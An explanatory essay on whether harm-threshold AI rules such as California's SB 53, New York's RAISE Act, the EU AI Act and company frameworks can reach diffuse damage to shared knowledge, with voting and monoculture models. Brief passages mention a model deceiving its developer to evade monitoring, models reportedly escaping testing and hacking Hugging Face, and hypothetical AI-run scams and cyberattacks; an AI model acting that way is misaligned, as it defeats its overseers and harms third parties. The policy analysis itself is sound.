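# Can AI Regulation Based on Harm Thresholds Address Damage to Shared Knowledge and Public Debate?

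## Harm thresholds, shared knowledge and three kinds of harm

A harm threshold is the kind or amount of harm that a law or policy requires before a duty, ban or remedy applies. Many rules on artificial intelligence contain one. The threshold in SB 53, California's 2025 statute on the most advanced AI models, is more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*.

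Such a threshold suits an explosion, a poisoning or a large cyberattack. Researchers also expect other kinds of damage from AI. AI systems might erode a society's shared knowledge and the quality of its public debate over many years, without injuring anyone in particular. Whether rules with harm thresholds can address such damage is partly a legal question and partly one for economics and moral philosophy.

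### Why lawmakers draw a line

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule. A regulator compares some quantity with a fixed value, and whoever exceeds that value faces more scrutiny. The quantity is often a measure of size. For example, US banks with at least $250 billion in assets get extra supervision, and the EU AI Act uses the amount of computation used to train a model. A harm threshold applies the same kind of rule to damage that has already happened or is likely to happen.

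New York State's rules on car crashes are an everyday example of a harm threshold. Insurance there pays an injured person's medical bills and part of their lost earnings, up to $50,000, whoever caused the crash. But under the New York State Senate's *Section 5104 Causes of action for personal injury*, a person can sue the other driver and recover for pain and suffering only "in the case of a serious injury". The New York State Senate's *Section 5102 Definitions* lists the injuries that qualify, including death, dismemberment, a fracture and the permanent loss of use of an organ. Someone with a broken finger can therefore sue for pain and suffering, but someone who has bad headaches for several weeks might not be able to.

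Legislators changed this threshold in May 2026. Until then, a temporary injury also qualified if it kept someone from nearly all their usual activities for 90 of the first 180 days after the crash. The new act removed that category, as the law firm Barclay Damon explained in *NYS Enacts Sweeping Auto Insurance Reforms Impacting Motor Vehicle Accident Claims* (2026). Courts will therefore no longer compensate pain from injuries that qualified only under that category.

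One reason to set a threshold is to let drivers, insurers and judges know beforehand which cases qualify. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments on an earlier version of the California report, want a threshold to be a "clear, measurable, and verifiable bar". They grant that its exact position is partly arbitrary, since a speed limit of 65 miles per hour differs little from one of 66. New York's old threshold apparently provided little certainty. The governor's office called its definition "vague, applied inconsistently", according to the Central New York Business Journal.

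A second reason is proportionality. Lawsuits and paperwork cost money, and New York's legislators wanted to reserve the courts for people with grave injuries. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* similarly argues that AI companies' obligations should match the risk, or they will use up resources that firms need and slow innovation.

The third reason is that harm thresholds restrain the state. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a society may use force against one of its members only to prevent harm to others. A harm threshold puts that principle into practice by requiring officials to identify a harm before they forbid or punish something. This matters most where officials may dislike an activity for reasons of their own, as governments often do with speech.

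Thresholds have drawbacks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* acknowledges that most risks vary continuously and that thresholds "necessarily center what can be measured" even when the underlying risk can't be measured. A fracture shows up on an X-ray, but it is much harder to say what measurement would reveal a decline in a country's shared knowledge.

### What "shared knowledge" covers

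Epistemology is the study of knowledge and of how people should work out what is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, its social branch studies how people can best do this with the help of other people and institutions, or sometimes in spite of them, and how groups pursue truth as groups. Collective epistemics means how well a group as a whole finds out, checks, shares and uses knowledge. It covers at least three fairly concrete things that can get worse.

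The first kind of harm is to the accuracy of a group's decisions. A town council judges whether the river defences will hold, a jury judges whether the defendant committed the crime, and voters judge whether a policy worked. Harm of this kind makes these groups right less often.

Harm can also affect the stock of public knowledge, meaning whatever anyone can look up (encyclopedias, journals, court records, local newspapers, answers on specialist forums) and the people who keep it correct. This stock decays without upkeep. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that people who rely on a language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, to understand a field for them never master it, and that the work of refining knowledge shrinks in proportion. The paper proposes a mechanism but doesn't estimate how fast this work shrinks or how much of the loss new experts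 or better tools might make up.

Third, people can lose the ability to agree on which sources to trust. Two neighbours who disagree about a vaccine can still settle it if both accept the same hospital statistics, but if they don't, more statistics won't help. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes several ways this can happen. AI systems displace human authorities because they are always available and sound expert, and personalised content leaves people with less shared understanding of events. Some people may give up checking information altogether once it becomes too hard. The same work cites declining trust in fact-checking organisations as a warning sign. That evidence is weaker than it looks, since lower trust is a loss only if the fact-checkers deserved the trust they had.

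These three things can change independently. If everyone in a country believes one official newspaper, they agree about sources but may be wrong about nearly everything. AI does not necessarily reduce any of the three. The forum post *AI for epistemics* lists ways AI could improve a society's reasoning, through tools that directly help people think and automation that leaves them more time and attention for working things out.

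### Harm without a particular victim

Where AI does have a negative effect, the harm will often be diffuse, meaning that it is spread over so many people that each person's share is tiny or nobody can trace it. Gomez and colleagues describe a related idea, "standing conditions", which are ongoing, low-severity harms across large populations, with no clear start, no end and no single incident that an investigator could isolate. Their examples include psychological harm from conversations with chatbots and the gradual erosion of reliable information.

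The two examples differ in whether the people harmed could be counted, which matters for thresholds. OpenAI has reported that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Some of them may come to serious harm, and an investigator could in principle find and count those who do. The erosion of reliable information may be entirely diffuse, with no such people to count.

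Much of the later discussion relies on a distinction that the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) makes in *Beyond the individual*. She follows the philosopher Joel Feinberg in treating harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, and she includes non-physical setbacks, such as the breach of a right. She then sorts harms by who holds the interest.

Her main example is a facial recognition system that works worse on people of colour. When police use it and wrongly single out one man because of his skin colour, he suffers individual harm, and a court could identify him. All the people whom the system treats this way suffer collective harm, which is the sum of what each of them suffers, and they may be strangers to one another. Societal harm is a setback to an interest that society at large holds. The system causes this harm too, because everyone, of any skin colour and whether or not a camera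 ever scans them, has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

A second example from Smuha is closer to public debate. In the Cambridge Analytica scandal, a firm used Facebook data to target people with political messages based on their psychological profiles. Such messages harm the voters they manipulate, but they also harm everyone who has to live with the election result, including people who never had a Facebook account.

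Smuha's central claim is that societal harm goes "over and above the sum of individual interests" and so does not reduce to the other two kinds. Her examples show convincingly that the harm reaches past the people whom a system directly handles. A sceptic could accept this and still say that an interest in fair elections belongs to individual voters, so the harm is still a sum of individual interests, spread over many more people. Smuha treats societal harm as a type of its own, and cites the sociologist Émile Durkheim, who thought of society as an entity in its own right. Her legal point depends little on settling this dispute, because a rule that counts only the people whom a system directly handles will miss the harm on either view.

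She also explains why lawsuits by those people will seldom address it. They may not know they were harmed, because the systems are opaque (she calls this the knowledge gap problem). They may have consented, in exchange for a free service, to the practice that harms others (the egocentrism problem). Or they may know and object, but find their own loss too small to justify the cost of a case. Smuha calls this last difficulty the threshold problem, but she means the point at which an injured person finds it worthwhile to sue, whereas a harm threshold is set by statute. A harm can meet the statutory threshold and still never reach a court because nobody finds it worth suing over.

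### Where collective harm shades into societal harm

Smuha's distinction between collective and societal harm is hard to apply. She writes that collective harm comes from the accumulation of similar individual harms, and that societal harm typically comes from the widespread, repetitive or accumulative character of a practice. Accumulation therefore does not distinguish the two. The size of the affected group does not help much either, because when nearly everyone uses a system, its users are a group about as large as society.

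Smuha points out that EU law has no separate definition of a societal interest. The closest it comes is Article 2 of the Treaty on European Union, which lists values such as democracy, equality and the rule of law and describes a society in which pluralism prevails. Shared knowledge is not on the list, though one could argue that democracy depends on it. The National Board of Trade Sweden's *Collective Societal Risks* uses one term for both kinds of harm.

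A rough test is to imagine compensating every member of the group and ask whether anything is still missing. If a phone company overcharges fifty million customers by one cent each, fifty million refunds put everything right. That harm is collective, and it is also very diffuse. Diffuseness describes how thinly a harm is spread, while Smuha's kinds describe whose interest it damages, so the two can combine in any way. If a police force pays damages to everyone its biased system singled out but keeps using the system, equal treatment is still missing. Damage to shared knowledge mostly resembles the police case, but not always. When a thousand patients act on the same wrong medical answer, most of the harm falls on those patients, and a court could add it up.

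### A chatbot that helps its users

The hardest case for a harm threshold is one in which the users do well. In a hypothetical example, most adults in a country consult the same chatbot every day. It answers most questions better than they would alone, so nearly all of them become better informed. It also gives everyone much the same answer from much the same sources. Because people can get a good answer in seconds, they gradually stop writing the encyclopedia entries, forum replies and local reports that the chatbot's answers came from. After some years, people's beliefs and their ways of finding things out are less varied, and fewer people maintain the public record. Both losses match published concerns. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) warns of "monocultures", in which many people come to rely on the same ways of gathering information, framing problems and weighing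 evidence. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* raises the concern about maintaining the public record.

Individual harm is rarer than it was before the chatbot, because people make fewer mistakes. The effects on users, added up answer by answer, are a large gain. If there is harm, it is mostly in Smuha's third category, and even that is debatable. Her definition requires a wrongful setback, and it is hard to say whom the developer has wronged when the product works and people chose to use it.

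Asking whether a harm threshold can deal with such a loss raises two questions, and a yes to one does not imply a yes to the other.

One question is whether legislators can write a threshold that counts diffuse harm. To some extent, they already write rules that add small harms together. Gomez and colleagues point to DORA, the EU's law on the digital resilience of financial firms, which requires a firm to combine related IT incidents that share a root cause, so several small incidents can together cross the reporting threshold. Adding up small losses would not be enough to cover shared knowledge. SB 53's thresholds count deaths, injuries and property damage, so lost knowledge would not meet them even if the numbers were lower. Legislators would have to recognise a new kind of harm, choose a unit for it, and decide whether to subtract the users' gains from it.

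Such a threshold, once written, might also not work in practice. When Gomez and colleagues tested their criteria for deciding which AI incidents should go to international authorities, they found that a continuous, worldwide harm meets some of the criteria all the time. A permanent alarm would be useless to regulators, but ignoring the harm would leave it unnoticed. They suggest reacting to abnormal changes in a harm's rate, severity or distribution, as banks do when they compare fraud losses with a baseline. For the chatbot, someone would need to have measured how varied and well maintained public knowledge was before most of the country started using the chatbot.

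## How a harm threshold decides which AI cases count

Before anyone measures what the chatbot has done to public knowledge, a law has to treat that kind of damage as something it covers. Most laws don't, and the required amount of harm is only part of the reason. A harm threshold can combine up to five tests, and a case that fails one of them fails altogether:

- The victim test: who has to suffer the harm, for example a person, a group or the owner of some property.
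- The severity test: how bad the harm has to be, and whether small harms to different people add up.
- The causation test: how closely the AI system has to be connected to the harm, and through what kind of behaviour.
- The single-event test: whether the harm has to come from one incident.
- The single-actor test: whether one company or person has to be responsible.

A car crash under New York's insurance law easily passes all five tests because one driver hits one person at one moment and breaks a bone. Harm that builds slowly and has many contributors can pass some of the tests and fail others.

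### Deaths, dollars and "a single incident"

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The harm threshold, which is the law's definition of "catastrophic risk", decides which dangers these companies have to deal with. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its assessments of that risk when it releases a model, and avoid misleading the public about it. The law also protects safety staff who report such a risk from retaliation.

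SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". Mild harm to millions of people doesn't count toward the injury threshold, because at least 51 people must die or be seriously injured. Property losses have no minimum per owner, and intangible property is included. If an AI system launched a cyberattack on its own and cost ten million small firms $101 each, the total of $1.01 billion would qualify. SB 53 therefore adds up tiny losses, as long as they are losses of property and come from one incident. Damage to shared knowledge doesn't count, because nobody owns the state of a country's public record and so nobody has lost property.

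To meet the causation test, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escape the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Answering questions does not in itself meet the test. SB 53 also excludes information that people can find in substantially similar form outside an AI model, which describes most of what the chatbot tells its users. That exclusion makes sense for weapons, because a model adds little danger by repeating publicly available information. It works badly for shared knowledge, because the damage comes from people no longer using and maintaining the other sources.

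The bar for reporting is lower. Developers have 15 days to tell California's Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident". An injury to one person is enough if it results from the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or from a loss of control over the model. One kind of incident requires no injury, but it must show materially increased catastrophic risk. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

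Even dramatic events can fall below this lower bar. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 after its own models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Under the definition's wording, an escape that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage seems to count only if the model also deceived its developer.

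The final text of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) defines catastrophic risk in almost the same words as SB 53 and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

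### Legislators chose the single-event test

Neither state started with this wording. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* summarises an earlier draft of SB 53, which required more than 100 victims but covered damage from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By the time a California Assembly committee analysed the bill, amendments had lowered the number to 50 and deleted "scheme, or course of conduct". New York's governor first signed a different text, in December 2025. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) defines "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damages to money or property, and does not require the harm to come from a single event.

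Suppose an AI system ran a scam on its own and took $1,500 from each of a million people over a year. The total is $1.5 billion, and the conduct would be theft if a human did it. New York's first text covers this case, and the early California draft very probably does too. Under the two final texts, the developer's lawyers would argue that there were a million incidents of $1,500 each.

A practical argument for the narrower wording is that a company with 15 days to report something needs to know when those days begin, and a single incident has a date. But New York's first text set a 72-hour deadline without a single-event test, so legislators evidently thought this was workable. They replaced that text about three months after the signing, too soon for anyone to find out whether it was.

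New York's final version is narrower than the first text in some respects, but its causation test is broader. The first text counted harm inflicted by another person only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable result, and the developer had a reasonable way to prevent it. Courts use similar ideas in product liability cases. That test would be a serious obstacle to covering damage to shared knowledge, since people who stop writing encyclopedia entries make that choice themselves. The final text requires only that the model materially contribute to the harm.

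Legislators usually justify a demanding threshold by pointing to the heavy duties it triggers. New York reduced the duties as well. The first version of its bill barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. The final version mainly requires disclosure, and the maximum penalty is $3 million.

From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend every year whether to update the state's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". "Catastrophic risk" is not on that list, so the state will regularly review which companies it covers but not which harms count. Proposals for a stronger law have not changed this so far. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting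 even stronger* (2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies, wider incident reporting and a power to order emergency shutdowns. The governor's office justifies them by the risk of catastrophic events.

Leaving slower damage out of SB 53 could lead later laws to leave it out too. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that the law is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. If companies have to assess and report only catastrophic risks, the law will produce little evidence for legislators who later want to act on slower damage.

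### Adding up a year of small losses

A harm threshold can drop the single-event test and count total harm instead. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to cybercrime, using expected annual harm as a common unit so that different AI companies' thresholds can be compared.

For each type of attack, they multiply the number of attempts per year by the probability that an attempt succeeds and the average harm when it does. They then estimate how many attempts an AI model would add. They base this on Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, and assume that anyone could use it through a public interface. For phishing, they start from 80 million attempts a year without AI and assume that the model adds 20 percent, or 16 million. If 12 percent of those succeed and each success costs $10,000, the extra harm is $19.2 billion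 a year. Adding the results for nine other types of attack brings the total to $67.9 billion a year.

| Type of attack | Harm per success | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, common malware, email fraud, ransomware against small firms | $10,000 to $550,000 | $49.65 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large firms | $4 million | $18 billion |
| Attacks through unknown software flaws or suppliers | $50 million to $500 million | about $0.24 billion |
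| Attacks on infrastructure or a whole country | $3 billion to $10 billion | about $0.01 billion |

Only the attacks in the last row would individually pass SB 53's $1 billion threshold, and they contribute roughly $10 million of the $67.9 billion. Nearly all the expected harm comes from events that each fall far below the threshold. Anterola and colleagues use $1 billion as a benchmark for annual harm, but they state that exceeding it is not the same as crossing SB 53's threshold.

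The figures are illustrative. The model depends on an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues divided that sum among the ten types of attack themselves, so the large share of small attacks is their assumption, not a finding. They also leave out the help that AI gives to defenders. In their tests of these choices, the total falls to $13.6 billion with the lowest estimate of global cybercrime. If AI defences cancelled all the extra harm in the first row, $18.25 billion would remain, most of it from $4 million attacks. Within the model, the conclusion that sub-threshold events together exceed $1 billion therefore holds up in these tests, although the specific dollar figures are uncertain.

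This calculation is harder to apply to shared knowledge because it needs a figure for the harm from each event. A successful phishing attack causes a financial loss, but there is no obvious figure for the harm from an AI-generated forum reply. The method already struggles with biological weapons, a much more tangible danger whose harm is measured in casualties. Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence on them was too thin to support any number.

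Anterola and colleagues found a way to set a threshold without estimating harm. For AI that speeds up AI research, they propose an alarm when a company's models improve at least five times faster than an earlier trend, measured over three months or more. A regulator could copy this for the chatbot and raise an alarm when, say, the number of people maintaining reference works falls five times faster than it used to. Such an alarm wouldn't show that AI caused the fall. Anterola and colleagues accept the same weakness in their own proposal, arguing that very fast AI progress is worrying whatever causes it. That is less clear for a fall in contributors, who may have left because better tools let fewer people do the work.

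### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU AI Act sets a harm threshold without a number. Article 5(1)(a), which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if three conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. That decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, "significant harm" to them, another person or a group.

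The Act does not require harm to come from a single event. Recital 29, a passage in the Act's preamble, includes harms "that may be accumulated over time". The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices list factors for deciding whether harm is significant, including its severity, cumulative effects, scale and reversibility, and the vulnerability of the people affected. Neither the recital nor the guidelines bind a court as the article does, but both support counting harm that builds up slowly.

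The final text of Article 5(1)(a) covers any kind of significant harm to individuals or groups, whereas the Commission's 2021 proposal covered only physical or psychological harm to a person. In Smuha's terms, the article now covers individual and collective harm but not societal harm, unless a court reads "group of persons" widely enough to include a whole electorate. The recital's main examples are harm to health and financial interests, so someone whose only loss is a poorer public debate would have difficulty showing that it qualifies.

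For the chatbot, though, the causation test matters most. A system that gives its honest best answer doesn't use a manipulative technique, even if it greatly changes what people believe. This limit protects a lot of ordinary persuasion. Under the recital, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves manipulation of this kind.

The AI Act has a different threshold for reporting. A "serious incident" is an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. A legislator who wanted to cover diffuse harm could build on the last item, which requires no injury, and on the word "indirectly", which loosens the causation test. But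 the definition still requires an incident or malfunction, and the chatbot is working as intended. In addition, the general duty to report falls on providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and a general chatbot is usually not one. The Act's separate systemic-risk duties for the most powerful general-purpose models use a broader idea of harm.

### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

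Company policies have harm thresholds too, and companies can change them without asking a legislature. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to test its models for certain dangerous abilities and to hold back a model that has them until safeguards are good enough. An ability gets this treatment only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- Plausible: there is an identifiable causal path from the ability to severe harm.
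- Measurable: tests can track how close a model comes to enabling the harm.
- Severe: the harm would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.
- Net new: nobody could have done this, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm immediately, or there is no feasible way to prevent it from following.

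OpenAI took these criteria partly from a similar framework at Meta. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself meet them. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, also covered persuasion, and OpenAI had a way of measuring it. In August 2024 the company rated its GPT-4o model a "medium" risk for persuasion. OpenAI removed the category in the 2025 version because, it said, persuasion risks don't fit the definition of severe harm. It added that many of these risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It said it would deal with them through other policies, including investigations of covert influence operations and a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying.

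OpenAI says it sets a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. Critics replied that persuasion is not a lesser harm. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Fortune in April 2025 that the change was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology and journalism, objected in the same article that the danger depends on context and is greater for children, for people who know little about AI, and in authoritarian states.

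These objections show that persuasion can do serious damage, but not that it meets OpenAI's definition, which counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. A manipulated election might not cause a calculable amount of any of these. The more basic disagreement is over what the definition should count. OpenAI's alternative measures also leave a gap, because a ban on political campaigning addresses customers who misuse a model, and in the chatbot case nobody misuses anything.

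The criteria leave more room for slow harm than they appear to. The definition of severe harm doesn't require a single event, and a slow harm can meet the fifth criterion if nobody can repair it. If the decline of public knowledge cost an economy hundreds of billions of dollars over twenty years and people couldn't rebuild what they had lost, it could meet both the severity criterion and the fifth. The difficulty would be measuring a model's contribution beforehand.

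Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework. A model reaches it if its manipulative abilities could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in identified high-stakes contexts, over the course of people's interactions with it, in a way that could reasonably be expected to result in additional harm "at severe scale". Two leading companies thus made opposite decisions about much the same danger in the same year. DeepMind's wording suits diffuse harm better, since expected harm can be a sum of many small effects and the interactions can go on for months. But it gives no figure for "severe scale", so it is hard for an outsider to check whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anterola and colleagues make the same criticism of company thresholds in general.

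### Small harm to many consumers

For decades, US consumer law has allowed small harms to many people to be added together. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against "unfair" business practices. Under the statute, a practice is unfair if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In its 1980 policy statement on unfairness, the FTC said an injury can be substantial if it does a small harm to a large number of people.

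Small losses to many people can meet a harm threshold, as they did in the FTC's case against the pest-control company Orkin. Orkin had promised about 207,000 customers a fixed annual fee and then raised it. Over four years it collected more than $7 million that it wasn't entitled to, or roughly $34 per customer. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding of substantial injury, which didn't require a single event or a seriously injured victim.

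However, the FTC's test doesn't extend easily to shared knowledge. The policy statement mainly covers harm to money, health and safety, and treats emotional or other subjective harm as ordinarily insufficient. The statute also bars the FTC from basing a finding of unfairness mainly on public policy, so an appeal to the value of an informed public wouldn't be enough. The FTC must also weigh the benefits, and while Orkin's customers got nothing in return for the higher fee, the chatbot's users get better answers than they had before.

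### The chatbot, test by test

In the chatbot case, the system works well, most adults use it, and the public record slowly decays. In the table below, "met" means that the case passes the test, and "not needed" means that the instrument doesn't contain that test.

| Instrument | Victim | Severity | Causation | Single event | Single actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the final RAISE Act | not met | not met | not met | not met | probably met |
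| RAISE Act as first signed | not met | not met | not met | not needed | unclear |
| AI Act, manipulation ban | unclear | unclear | not met | not needed | met |
| AI Act, serious incident | not met | not met | not met | not met | not met |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | unclear | unclear | unclear | not needed if irreparable | met |
| DeepMind's manipulation threshold | not needed | unclear | not met | not needed | met |
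| FTC unfairness test | unclear | not met, since benefits count | probably met | not needed | met |

The single-event test is the easiest to remove, as New York's first text shows, but removing it would not bring the chatbot under any of these instruments. The causation test excludes the chatbot more often, because most of the instruments require the AI system to do something wrong or dangerous before anyone looks at the harm. That requirement is harder to give up, because without it a company could be in breach for giving people accurate answers they wanted.

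Much depends on the developer's conduct. If the developer had secretly adjusted the answers to favour one political party, that would count as a deceptive technique, and both the EU ban and DeepMind's threshold could plausibly apply, although someone would still have to show significant or severe harm. SB 53 would still not cover the case, because slanted answers are not on its list of dangerous conduct.

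## How a group can know less while each member does better

The chatbot does not meet the victim test in most of these laws because its users make fewer mistakes with it than without it. A country could still end up knowing less as a group. Economists, computer scientists and philosophers have modelled how this can happen even when the AI works as intended and each user gains from it. They have also identified conditions under which the group gains too, and those conditions may be common.

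### A majority that copies one adviser

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published a theorem about majority voting. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the theorem's assumptions. Everybody votes for one of two options, one of which is correct. All voters are equally likely to be right, with a probability above one half, and they make mistakes independently of one another. If these assumptions hold, the majority is right more often than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100 percent as the group grows.

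Suppose a town has 101 voters who are each right 60 percent of the time. The majority is right when at least 51 of them are. The probability that exactly j voters are right is

C(101, j) × 0.6^j × 0.4^(101 − j)

where C(101, j) is the number of ways to choose j people from 101. Adding this up for every j from 51 to 101 gives 97.9 percent. Each voter is a mediocre judge, but the mistakes mostly cancel out.

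Now suppose an AI is right 80 percent of the time and 20 of the voters start copying it. Each of the 20 becomes much more accurate, but they also vote as a block, so there are two cases:

- If the AI is right, the block supplies 20 correct votes, and the majority needs only 31 more from the other 81 voters. It gets them more than 99.9 percent of the time.
- If the AI is wrong, all 51 correct votes have to come from the other 81. That means 63 percent of them must be right, when on average only 60 percent are. This happens 33.6 percent of the time.

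The majority is therefore right in 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 33.6 = 86.7 percent of votes. The same steps give the other rows of this table:

| Copiers | Average accuracy of a voter | Majority right when the AI is right | Majority right when the AI is wrong | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.0% | – | – | 97.9% |
| 3 | 60.6% | 99.0% | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| 10 | 62.0% | 99.9% | 81.0% | 96.1% |
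| 20 | 64.0% | 100.0% | 33.6% | 86.7% |
| 40 | 67.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 80.0% |

With 40 copiers, the average voter is more accurate than before, but the town makes the wrong decision about ten times as often. Nobody in the town could bring a case over this. If the vote was about river defences and the river floods, the victims can't show that the AI caused the wrong decision, because the town sometimes voted wrongly before and each copier had good reason to trust the AI.

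A little copying helps, as the row with three copiers shows. An adviser who is right 80 percent of the time should count for more than one vote, and three copiers give it roughly the right weight. The philosopher Estlund similarly argues in *Opinion Leaders, Independence, and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* that having an influential adviser doesn't settle whether voters are still independent. The damage in the example comes from giving one adviser far too many votes.

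The result reverses if the AI is accurate enough. For the group to match its original 97.9 percent, the AI would have to be right about 90 percent of the time with 10 copiers, 97 percent with 20 and 98 percent with 40. On questions that an AI answers almost perfectly, such as the boiling point of a chemical, having everyone copy it does no harm or even helps. The risk is greatest on questions where the AI is more accurate than each individual but still often wrong, and many political questions may be like that.

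The result also reverses if the voters already tended to be wrong on the same occasions. Suppose 40 of the 101 had always copied one newspaper that was right 60 percent of the time. Each voter would still be right 60 percent of the time, but so would the majority. If those 40 switched to the AI, the majority's accuracy would rise from 60 to 80 percent.

It doesn't take a block of loyal readers to produce this effect. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) contains a formula for very large groups whose members share a hidden source of error. The majority is right with probability

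Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is the accuracy of each member, ρ is the correlation that the shared source creates, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance from the average into a probability. Without any correlation, a very large group is almost always right. If p is 0.6 and ρ is only 0.1, the group is right 79 percent of the time, however many people vote. This is slightly worse than the AI, so the group would lose no accuracy by copying the AI.

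Consulting several AIs is only a partial remedy, because AIs make correlated errors too. The paper applied its formula to agents that are each right 80 percent of the time, using correlations measured between models from different families. Even with an unlimited number of agents, between 21 and 90 percent of a single agent's error remained, so a 20 percent error rate would fall to between 4 and 18 percent.

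An experiment on cancer diagnosis suggests that real people can be closer to the newspaper readers than to Condorcet's voters. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) compared diagnoses made with and without AI help, then combined individual answers into committees. Without AI, individuals were right 67.8 percent of the time and committee majorities 70.5 percent. Voting added little because people kept making the same mistakes. With AI help during the task, individuals reached 75.5 percent and majorities 82.6 percent, and a score for shared errors fell from 47 to 26. The AI made participants more accurate, and it made their remaining mistakes more varied, unlike in the town.

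Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, see a basic tension between the theorem's two main premises, that voters are competent and that they are independent. Competent voters have usually read the same reliable sources, so their errors coincide. The 97.9 percent is therefore an ideal that no real electorate reaches, and using it as the baseline exaggerates what an AI could destroy. The fair baseline is how people judged before AI, when they already copied newspapers and opinion leaders.

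### Two firms and one ranking

The town's loss depends on people pooling their judgments in a vote. Kleinberg and Raghavan found in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) that a monoculture can cause a similar loss when nobody votes and everyone tries to make a good choice.

In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or with an algorithm that anyone can buy. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking. A coin toss decides which firm hires first, and each firm takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

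A worked example shows the problem. Say there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to any firm. To represent errors, take one of the two kinds of ranking model that Kleinberg and Raghavan study, the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with every pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. For the recruiters, each misordered pair multiplies the probability by 0.5, and for the algorithm by 0.46. The recruiters then put the best candidate first 57 percent of the time and the algorithm 60 percent. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires:

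| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 63.8 | 61.8 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. If the other firm uses its own recruiters, a firm gets 63.8 with the algorithm and 62.1 without it. If the other firm uses the algorithm, those figures are 61.8 and 61.4. So both firms buy the algorithm and both get 61.8, which is less than the 62.1 they got when both used their own recruiters. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

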